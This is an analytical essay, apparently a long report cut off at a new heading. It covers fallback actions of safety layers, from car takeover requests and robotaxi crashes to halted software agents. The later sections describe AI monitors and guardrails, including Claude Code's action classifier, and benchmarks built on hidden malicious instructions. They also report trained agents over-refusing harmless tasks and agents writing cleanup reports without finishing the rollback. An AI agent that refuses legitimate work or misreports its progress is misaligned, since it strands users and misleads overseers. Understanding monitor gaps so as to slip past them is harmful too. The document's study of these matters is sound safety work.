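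Most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The experimenters had kept the next lane empty, so nobody hit a car there, but on a real motorway some of these manoeuvres could have caused a crash. The analysis included only 28 drivers using automation and 13 driving manually. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant, but the difference between automated and manual driving was significant at both lengths of warning.

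The experiment also lets us calculate how much harder a car must brake after a handover. With five seconds to go at 120 km/h, the car was 167 metres from the crash. If the automation had started braking then, a steady 3.3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. A driver who starts braking 2.06 seconds later has only 98 metres left and must brake at 5.7 metres per second squared, assuming the car holds its speed until then. A handover can thus turn moderate braking into the hard braking that causes rear-end crashes. Gold and colleagues noted that the sudden braking needlessly endangered following vehicles. If the car brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared while it waits for the driver, the driver needs only about 4.2.

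The effects of a handover can last much longer than the first manoeuvre. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both, drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds, then made many. Their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre.

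These drivers faced no emergency when the automation switched off, so they could have managed a shorter lag than ten seconds. Merat and colleagues also did not compare steering during the settling period with that of people who had been driving manually, so it is hard to judge how dangerous the period was.

Drivers in the study controlled the car better after the regular switch-offs than after those that followed a long glance away. A safety layer that responds to inattention by handing over control therefore does so when drivers are less ready to take it. The handovers might still work as training, since about half the drivers had learned by the third switch-off to keep their eyes on the road. Warning drivers while the automation keeps steering could teach the same habit with less risk.

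Drivers take over better when they have more notice. Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, gave 16 drivers either five or 50 seconds' notice of a non-emergency handover. With 50 seconds, drivers controlled their speed better and were more aware of surrounding traffic. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, likewise found that earlier takeover requests led to safer responses when a conflict followed.

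### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Throughout the ten seconds, the system has to keep driving and brake or steer to avoid any imminent collision.

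The rule therefore makes stopping the car, rather than the request, the fallback action. If the driver sleeps through the tone, the car stops instead of continuing with nobody steering. The limit on deceleration also protects people in the cars behind. In the earlier two-car example, the second driver had no trouble stopping when the first car braked at this rate.

At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 139 metres to stop at the permitted rate, a total of 472 metres. For a predictable event, such as the end of the stretch on which the system may operate, the regulation requires a takeover request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A system with a map can do this. But no system can reliably detect a crashed car 472 metres away, so it has to handle sudden hazards itself.

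Ten seconds is reasonable by the standards of the older research. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver and another that considered ten adequate. But ten seconds would not have been enough for the slowest driver in the Southampton experiment. That driver's car could have begun to stop about 15 seconds before the driver took over. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, as the next section explains.

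### Autopilot's last second

Some handovers come too late for the driver to avoid a crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examines 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Even the fastest group in the 129 takeover experiments needed an average of 0.69 seconds to respond, and a driver who reacts that quickly still has to avoid the obstacle.

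Autopilot would probably have hit the same vehicles if it had stayed on, so the late handover probably failed to prevent these crashes rather than causing them. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, but neither the driver nor the automation had dealt with it by the final second. NHTSA does not say why Autopilot disengaged, so the crashes are better evidence about how little a driver can do in one second than about the design of any particular safety monitor.

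The drivers also looked ready by the car's measure. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, every driver had their hands on the wheel before impact, yet none took evasive action between two and five seconds before it. Detecting hands on the wheel can show that a driver has completed one stage of a takeover, but not whether the driver has understood the scene.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which gives the investigation's final results, reports the same pattern in a larger set of crashes. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure this. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures can't show how often drivers fail to take over, because successful takeovers don't produce crash reports.

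The investigators also identified 55 crashes in which drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, usually by turning the wheel too firmly. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the steering switched off. A driver who doesn't know that a handover has happened can't begin to take over. Leaving the cruise control on made matters worse, since slowing down would have given the driver more time and a clue that something had changed.

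### A remote operator hits a barricade

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the regulator's record, gives Tesla's account of a robotaxi crash in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The safety monitor on board asked for help with navigation while the car was driving along a street. A remote operator took control while the car was stopped, drove it straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The collision scraped the front left wing and tyre. There were no passengers, and the record lists no injuries.

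This operator did not have to react within seconds, because the car was stationary. The takeover more likely failed because the operator misunderstood the scene or steered badly. Remote operators see the road through cameras and a data link, which can hide things and add delay. It is unclear from the record whether either problem contributed to the collision, or why the monitor, who was in the car, did not prevent it.

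If the car would otherwise have stayed where it was, the scrape was induced harm, although a car left standing in the street also has some chance of being hit. If the automation would have driven on, it might have hit the barricade or steered round it. The damage was trivial, but the case shows why an assessment has to specify what the car would have done without the handover.

The categories in the official crash record list the automated system as "Verified Engaged" and the type of driver or operator as "None", although a remote human operator was driving. Only the written narrative mentions the operator, and Tesla had asked the regulator to redact parts of its reports as confidential business information, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Anyone who counted crashes from the categories alone would have blamed the automation for this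 collision.

Electrek (2026) reports that the narratives Tesla released in May revealed another such crash. In July 2025, a robotaxi failed to move forward, and a remote operator drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. For a third crash, in Houston, Tesla listed the operator as remote for the first time. Calculating a crash rate from these three crashes would require knowing how many times remote operators drove. Operators may also do worse when many vehicles stop at once and need help, which the next section covers.

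### Counting past the handover

The Austin record made the automation look worse than it was. More often, the risk is that a company stops counting crashes once the human takes over, which makes its system look better. Suppose a safety layer hands control to the driver in 1,000 difficult situations, with four seconds' notice each time. The automation would have crashed in 10% of them if it had kept control, and the drivers crash in 20%. The handovers have raised the number of crashes from 100 to 200, so the risk ratio is 2.

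A human is driving in all 200 crashes, so a log that records only crashes under automated control would contain none. The company could truthfully report that its software had not crashed once in 1,000 difficult situations. But the automation would have crashed in only 100 of those situations, so at least 100 of the 200 crashes are induced harm.

To avoid this error, an analyst has to follow each event from the trigger to its outcome, regardless of who is driving at the end. The analyst also needs a crash rate for humans who take over in these conditions. People rarely crash in ordinary driving, but that is a poor guide to how someone will do if they were reading four seconds ago and now face a situation hard enough to trigger the layer. The automation's 10% has to come from the same hard situations, because its overall crash rate would make it look much safer than it is in them.

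NHTSA's reporting order partly corrects the crash count. Companies must report a sufficiently serious crash if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash therefore still enters the federal data if the automation switches off one second before impact.

Thirty seconds may be too short, though. In the experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle, so a crash could happen after the window ends but while the driver is still recovering from the handover. A longer window would catch more of these crashes, but also more that had nothing to do with the handover, such as when a driver takes over smoothly and is hit at a red light a minute later. The window can only identify crashes worth examining. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines the data fields, also warns that reports may be incomplete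 or unverified.

### When a handover lowers the risk

Whether to hand over control depends on how likely the automation is to fail and how much time the human has. Suppose that drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that a driver avoids the crash by acting before the notice runs out. The last three columns of the table give the risk ratio for different probabilities that the automation would have crashed.

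| Notice | Drivers who act too late | Automation fails in 50% | Automation fails in 10% | Automation fails in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 20% | 0.4 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 s | 9.4% | 0.19 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| 7 s | 2.1% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

With four seconds' notice, a handover doubles the risk if the automation would have failed in 10% of cases, but cuts it by more than half if the automation would have failed in 50%. A handover starts to reduce the risk at about five seconds' notice when the automation would fail in 10% of cases, and at about eight seconds when it would fail in only 1%. A handover rule that reduced risk with an early version of the software can therefore increase it as the software improves, even if the drivers are no worse than before. They may well get worse, since better software would give them less practice at taking over.

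The table does not account for drivers who act at the last moment and still crash, or who swerve hastily and hit someone else, so it makes handing over control look safer than it is. It also assumes that drivers take equally long to respond however much notice they get. Real drivers hurry when they have less time, so this assumption makes handing over look more dangerous than it is. The exact break-even points therefore mean little, but the notice a driver needs does grow as the automation gets more reliable.

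The case for handing over is strongest when the human has information the software lacks. An automated car may fail to interpret a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, but most drivers would understand the gesture within a few seconds. If the car can slow down or wait while the driver looks, handing over adds little risk. The same reasoning supports approval prompts for software agents, which a later section discusses, when the agent can safely pause and the person approving knows what the task is for.

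A planned handover at the end of a motorway is another good case. The need for the driver is predictable minutes ahead, so the system can give a request like the 50-second one in the experiment by Pampel and colleagues. It can keep steering until the driver has had time to look around, and if the driver never responds, it still has enough road left to stop or take an earlier exit.

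## When is stopping the wrong backup for a vehicle or robot?

Stopping is the wrong backup when other traffic is likely to hit the stopped machine, when somebody urgently needs the space it occupies, or when the machine does damage while stopping. Most designs still end in a stop, because a vehicle that can't drive on and has no human to take over has few other options. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it seeks a stopped or otherwise stable state that engineers call the minimal risk condition.

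A "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest available risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway can therefore satisfy the definition.

The danger of such a stop depends first on where the car stops. If it stops just beyond a bend, drivers behind may not see it until they are 80 metres away. A driver travelling at 31 metres per second (70 mph) who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 115 metres to stop, and would hit the car at about 22 metres per second. On a straight road with a clear view, the same driver would see the car early enough to stop.

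The risk also grows the longer the car stays stopped. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, ten drivers have to notice the car and avoid it during a 30-second stop. A 20-minute wait for a recovery truck raises that to 400. If one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid the car, the probability of a crash rises from 0.1% to about 4%.

Neither calculation includes people who are nowhere near the car. A robotaxi that stops across the exit of a fire station can lead to someone's death by delaying a fire engine, even if nothing ever hits the robotaxi.

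### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why and filed a redacted version of the analysis with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

A human driver in the next lane had struck the woman and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

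A frontal collision with a person should have led to an emergency stop, but a side collision led to a milder response in which the car moved to the outermost lane to get clear of traffic. The software located the impact using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser pulses, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

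The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even for a side impact. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. Exponent calls the misread collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite misreading the collision.

Remote staff had no chance to intervene. According to Koopman's timeline, they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. He argues that the car should not have moved without their approval. Exponent similarly concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

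A cruder check ended the manoeuvre when the trapped woman's body made one rear wheel turn out of step with the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never detected a person under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

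Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 copies of the software, describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions because it takes the car out of traffic. But further movement can also worsen injuries or cause another crash, as the regulator, NHTSA, notes in its letter on the recall, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Any further injury from the dragging is induced harm, because the car had already stopped and would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed there.

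Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one per 100 million. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, although Cruise would not have made the estimate without the crash.

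The company's fix would have kept the car stationary in this case. A more general fix could keep the car still after any collision until someone confirms that nobody is trapped. The motorway figures above suggest that a half-minute pause adds little risk. But if remote staff are the ones confirming, they have to be free to answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

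Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, which left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

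Police had to direct traffic by hand, and Waymo reports that the city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home. As officials urged people to leave the streets to emergency crews, Waymo suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening.

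It is hard to say how much of the gridlock Waymo caused, since dark signals cause jams even without robotaxis. Waymo's account omits how many cars stopped and for how long, so the 7,000 crossings are not enough to calculate a success rate.

The episode is an example of correlated fallback, in which one event triggers the same fallback action in many machines at once. A precaution that works in small outages can fail in a large one. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis share 12 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request. The team can then answer 24 requests a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends ten a minute, and hardly any car has to wait.

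Suppose a power cut raises the rate to 40 requests a minute while all the cars are moving. After 15 minutes, about 180 cars are standing at junctions. The number levels off at about 400 because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, each car waits about 17 minutes. No lasting backlog forms below 24 requests a minute, so a company could handle ten small outages without trouble and learn almost nothing about how its fleet would cope with a big one.

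In this model, either doubling the staff or halving the requests would prevent the backlog. Waymo chose to reduce requests, with an update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This removes a delay but also a check, so if the outage information is wrong, many cars may make the same mistake at once.

According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. A risk assessment for a single vehicle also misses how stopped cars affect each other. Drivers can go round 400 cars that each block a junction for ten minutes on different days of the year, but if all 400 do so on one evening, they may block the detours too.

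An earthquake could be worse, because it might take down the mobile network along with the power and leave the cars unable to reach remote staff. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

### Harm without a collision

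Emergency crews in San Francisco had complained about robotaxis long before the power cut. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites at least 55 reported incidents of interference with emergency operations, a count that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but they delayed crews and took up their attention. Koopman and Widen also describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that people attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network, and ask what would happen if a power cut affected traffic signals.

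They argue that the usual definitions of safety miss this kind of harm. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines harm as physical injury to people, and a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction. If a robotaxi stops because it cannot interpret a scene and blocks a fire engine, it has done what its designers intended and has injured nobody directly. ISO 21448 adds hazards that come from incomplete requirements or technical limits, but still assumes that most losses will be crashes. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also counts damage to property and the environment, but it leaves developers room to define "safe" in their own safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe.

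Koopman and Widen propose these definitions instead:

- A loss is any adverse outcome, including "negative societal externalities", whoever is to blame for it.
- Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with the importance of the consequences to stakeholders.
- A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system.
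- A system is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints.

The definition of risk explicitly covers correlated losses, so it would include a fleet that stops all at once. Constraints make the idea practical, because a car company can't analyse every hazard in a city but can follow rules. For example, a robotaxi should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. It should also avoid a road where a robotaxi ahead has got stuck.

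Koopman and Widen object to stretching the existing definitions to cover such cases, because companies concerned only with compliance will choose whichever reading costs them least. That seems right, but constraints can conflict. After a collision with a pedestrian, a rule to clear the lane for an ambulance would require the car to move, while a rule to protect anyone trapped would require it to stay, so somebody has to rank the two in advance.

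The proposal's definition of loss is also very broad. Its examples of safety problems include robotaxis drawing passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving. No monitor in a car could detect that or choose a fallback action for it. The most useful part of the proposal for designing a safety layer is the narrower point that a blocked road and a delayed ambulance count as losses, even if the car never touches anyone.

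### Robots that can't simply stop

Warehouse robots have a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a proposal by a safety chief at Amazon Robotics, starts with a robot whose local safety logic allows only normal operation or an emergency stop. The robot carries goods among human workers at up to 2 metres per second. Negri lists being unable to move as a hazard, alongside getting too close to a worker, and gives the example of a robot that misidentifies an object and stays stopped when nobody is there.

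His proposed supervisor can also change the robot's operating mode or slow it down. If a sensor degrades or the inputs look unlike the training data, the robot has to slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within two seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, a quarter of its top speed, the robot has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at top speed.

The proposal also requires that interventions introduce no new hazards, but its acceptance test allows just under 2% of them to do so. If 40 robots in a zone each had ten interventions a day, the system could pass even if nearly eight interventions a day created a new hazard. The 2% limit is a target, and Amazon had yet to schedule the first pilot with ten robots.

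When an emergency stop cuts the power, a wheeled robot on a level floor stays where it is, but a two-legged robot falls over because it needs its motors to balance. An arm holding up a load may drop it, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A box dropped from 1.5 metres reaches the floor in 0.55 seconds, travelling at 5.4 metres per second.

Industrial arms often have spring-applied brakes that hold the joints in place when the power fails. Such brakes help less with legged robots, because a robot with locked joints can still topple. It needs to sit or kneel before cutting the power. But lowering itself takes time and requires working motors and a working controller, and a faulty controller may be the reason somebody pressed the stop button.

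### Alternatives to an immediate stop

One alternative is a ranked list of fallback actions, from which the vehicle uses the least disruptive one it can still carry out. The crash analysis Cruise filed includes the company's list, summarised here.

| Level | Condition of the car | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under tighter limits if needed, then return to base |
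| 3 | Degraded driving performance | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually, steering clear of junctions and other high-risk areas |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The list reserves stopping in the lane for cars that can do nothing better, which should prevent many needless obstructions. But it ranks situations only by the car's condition, so it would call for no fallback action when a car in perfect working order has a person trapped underneath. A longer list would also give the software more ways to choose wrongly. Cruise had a separate procedure for collisions, and it chose the wrong response because it misclassified the impact.

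Continuing at low speed keeps the road open and shortens the stopping distance, but it can still cause harm. The Cruise car never exceeded 7.7 mph while it dragged the pedestrian. On a motorway, a car moving at 5 metres per second still has traffic closing on it at 26 metres per second, so it is little safer than a stopped car. Low speed works better in a warehouse, where everything else moves slowly too.

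A vehicle can also drive on to a better stopping place, but it needs a working map, sensors and steering when something has already gone wrong. A kerb with room for one robotaxi may not have room for the next 50, and fire crews may need the same kerb in a citywide emergency. An operator can assign places and stagger the cars' return, but only while the cars can still receive instructions.

A stop with a time limit can combine these options. The car holds still while its sensors or remote staff check for trapped people, then moves somewhere better if they find no one. The designer still has to decide what the car does if the time runs out without an answer. Staying put is the better default just after a collision, when someone may be under the car, but moving is better if there has been no collision and a fire engine is waiting behind.

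## What does a halted software agent leave behind, and can it be undone?

A halted software agent leaves behind every change it has made to other systems. People can usually reverse changes to files and databases if someone kept a copy, but they can't recall an email. Halting an agent partway through a task can also do more damage than letting it finish or never starting the task, for example when the agent has locked a firm's customers out of their accounts and not yet let them back in.

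A software agent here means a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. A single request, such as "move the customer database", can require a series of calls that change outside systems one step at a time. Between calls, those systems are in temporary states meant to last a few minutes at most. A safety layer that checks each call separately can halt the task in any of these states.

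### A database move, halted at each step

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent closes customer access so that no records change during the move, and takes a snapshot, a full copy of the data at one moment. It then copies the rows into the new database, deletes the old table, redirects the firm's application to the new database and reopens access.

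| Last step completed | What a halt leaves | Shortest way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close access | Old data intact, customers locked out | Reopen access |
| 2. Take a snapshot | The same, plus an extra copy of everyone's records | Reopen access and secure the snapshot |
| 3. Copy the rows | Two full sets of records, customers locked out | Reopen access to the old database |
| 4. Delete the old table | Application points to a table that no longer exists, customers locked out | Redirect the application, then reopen access |
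| 5. Redirect the application | New database ready, customers locked out | Reopen access |
| 6. Reopen access | A finished task | None needed |

A halt after any of the first five steps locks customers out, even if the data is safe. Before the deletion at step 4, it is quicker to recover by undoing the completed steps, but after it, finishing the remaining ones is quicker, so neither "always undo" nor "always finish" works as a general rule.

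A halt can also come partway through a step. If the agent has copied only six million of ten million rows, the new table looks normal to anyone who opens it, but four million customer records are missing. Someone who assumes the copy finished and resumes at step 4 would delete the only live version of those records, and the firm could then recover them only from the snapshot.

Small error rates add up over a task like this. If the layer wrongly blocks 2% of calls and each block ends the task, a harmless six-step move has an 11% chance of being halted. In 9% of all such moves, the halt comes after step 1 and leaves customers locked out.

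The agent could remove the worst of these midpoints by deleting the old table last, perhaps a week after the move. The firm could then easily go back until it was confident that the new database worked. This requires no change to the safety layer, but somebody has to plan the order of the steps before the agent starts.

### Blocking a call, ending the session or changing the model

The mildest fallback action is to block one call and let the agent continue. Anthropic documents how this works in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model reviews most shell commands and network requests before they run. By default, it blocks production deployments, database migrations and many kinds of deletion. When it blocks a call, Claude receives a reason. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude then usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the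 user for permission.

Blocking one call is safe only if the later steps don't depend on it. If the layer blocks the deletion in step 4 and the agent goes on to redirect the application, the firm keeps an old table it no longer needs. But the application ends up with an empty database if the layer blocks the copying in step 3 and the agent goes on to the deletion. A capable agent would probably notice that the copying was blocked, but the layer is there because the agent makes mistakes, so its design shouldn't rely on the agent noticing.

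The classifier may also lack the information to distinguish a safe deletion from a disastrous one. Claude Code leaves the results of tool calls out of the requests it sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier cannot distinguish a copy command that succeeded from one that failed halfway.

Claude Code makes up for this in one common case. Before a command that would discard uncommitted code changes, it checks whether any exist and gives the classifier the answer. Developers can attach similar notes to other results, so a firm could supply each table's row count before the agent deletes a table.

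After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user to approve actions. This hands control to a human, who has more time to respond than a driver taking over from an automated car. But if the agent has already closed access, customers stay locked out until somebody answers the prompt.

In an automated run with nobody to ask, Claude Code rejects the call and lets Claude keep working. In April 2026, the unofficial guide Claude Almanac described a different rule, under which repeated blocks aborted such a run. Continuing can be safer because the agent may be able to reopen access, but aborting can be safer if the agent has misunderstood its task and may do more damage.

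Ending the session is a more drastic fallback, and it discards much of the agent's record of what it was doing. A new session has to inspect the systems to work out which rows the old one copied and why access is closed. Permission rules can also make cleanup harder. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks Claude from deleting a stored resource it did not create in the current session, unless the user named it. A new session that tries to remove the half-filled table could therefore trigger the safety layer again.

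A fault in the safety layer can also halt tasks. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action it is supposed to review, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten consecutive responses without a verdict it can stop the agent's turn. Letting unreviewed actions through would defeat the purpose of the review, but a fault in a shared service could interrupt many agents at once, wherever they were in their tasks, much as the San Francisco power cut stranded many robotaxis.

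The third fallback action is to pass the task to a weaker model, on the theory that it can do less deliberate harm. The weaker model then has to finish or reverse a job it didn't plan, working from another model's notes, and it may be more likely to overlook that the copy is incomplete. The handover can also require more human attention. Auto mode doesn't support some older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a person might have to approve steps that the classifier had been reviewing.

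It is also unclear which substitute is safer. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in up to three agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Each of the 128 test cases contained a hidden malicious instruction. The same model, GLM-5.2, carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7% of runs in one harness and 12.6% in another, and the ranking of the models changed between harnesses. Designers therefore have to test a substitute in the harness where it will take over, preferably on half-finished tasks.

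### Tests of guardrails

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested whether a guardrail, a layer that reviews an agent's actions, makes ordinary computer tasks safer. They built 45 desktop tasks in which the instruction was harmless but the computer contained a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also holds history the agent should keep. Deleting all the history is easier and still satisfies the instruction.

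The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original version of every task. The guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each action and explained any objection. If it rejected three proposals in a row from the same state, the run ended. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 | 28 |
| Finished unsafely | 17 | 15 |
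| Halted after three rejections | – | 2 |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run. It also halted a run that had finished safely without it. With 45 tasks, differences of one or two runs could easily be due to chance, so the result suggests little or no improvement. The same guardrail was right about 80% of the time when it judged single actions in a separate test, but only about half the time on actions taken from the tasks with traps. Newer models may do better at both jobs.

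Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan counted the two halted runs as unsuccessful and did not report what state the runs left the computer in. The unsafe run may have deleted some files before the halt, and the safe one may have been one click from finishing. The benchmark already checks things like file contents and permissions at the end of a run, so it could be used to find out. The researchers also stopped ordinary runs after two or four steps to collect realistic situations, from which they built two thirds of the single-action test. But they used these half-finished states only to test the guardrail and did not assess how much harm each would do if the agent never resumed.

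*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines when a monitor should intervene. It marks three points in each recorded unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. During training, the monitor's score for each decision depended on where the decision fell relative to these points.

| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
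|---|---|---|---|
| No risk visible yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, policy not yet violated | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Policy violation, harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

This is more refined than a simple label of safe or unsafe, and it makes sense to prefer asking while there is time. However, the schedule gives the same reward for a stop whatever the agent has already changed. In the database example, the first sign of trouble might be an error message during the copying, and the last preventable step is the deletion. Customers are already locked out by either point. Stopping would have done the least harm before step 1, when there was no risk to see.

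On 1,260 unsafe runs, the larger of two StepSafe models first intervened too late or never in 10.9% of cases, in 29.3% at the last step where harm could still be prevented, and in about 60% before that step. Gu and colleagues count an intervention two or more steps before that point as early, since it interrupts harmless actions. If a task is harmful to leave half-finished, an early stop may leave less to clean up. The experiment couldn't measure this because the monitor was tested on recordings, where a stop only ends the replay.

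False triggers are a bigger concern for half-finished tasks. Across all the benchmarks, the larger model interrupted 25.2% of safe runs and failed to intervene in time in 21.7% of unsafe ones. If 1% of an agent's tasks were unsafe, then out of 1,000 tasks the monitor would catch about eight of the ten unsafe ones and interrupt about 250 of the 990 safe ones, or roughly 32 false triggers for each success. The monitor may wrongly interrupt real tasks less often than benchmark tasks, and some of the interruptions would be questions rather than stops. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of interrupting safe runs of any monitor in the comparison, at 11.5%.

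HarnessRisk tests cleanup more directly. In 21 of its cases, the agent starts from a contaminated system and has to investigate and repair it, for example by rolling back changes or revoking a stolen credential. None of the nine earlier benchmarks that Bai and colleagues compare with theirs covers recovery. They found that agents often recognised the contamination but left the unsafe credential, extension or policy in place, or wrote a report without completing the rollback. This finding comes from reading representative runs, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The recovery records also contained malicious instructions, which an agent cleaning up after an ordinary halt would not usually face. Still, a layer that halts one agent and uses another to clean up should check the systems afterwards, because the second agent may report the problem without fixing it.

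### Defences that leave agents worse off

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that some defences make agents both less useful and less safe. They criticise training models to refuse suspicious requests, a method developers first used for chatbots. Refusing prevents harm from text because the text never appears, but the danger of an action depends on whether the user authorised it, which the wording of a request may not reveal. Refusing also "strands the user", in their phrase, when the task was legitimate.

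In earlier experiments, models trained to resist hidden instructions failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The damage grew in longer tasks because the surrounding software retried the step after a mistaken refusal, the same words triggered another refusal, and the run failed. The share of runs that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%. The trained models also remained easy to fool. In one type of attack, the original model refused a disguised request to delete a user's account, while a trained one carried it out 78% of the time.

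These results concern habits trained into the agent, so they don't show that a separate runtime layer would do equally badly. Li and Zhao recommend a separate layer, which compares each action with the authority the user granted and then permits it, narrows it or refers it to a person. But the retry problem can affect any layer that gives the same answer every time, and it may have affected the two halted OSGuard runs. Checking authority also won't, by itself, detect a point where halting would do harm. Even if the firm had authorised all six steps of the database move, a halt after the first would still lock its customers out.

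### Avoiding bad midpoints

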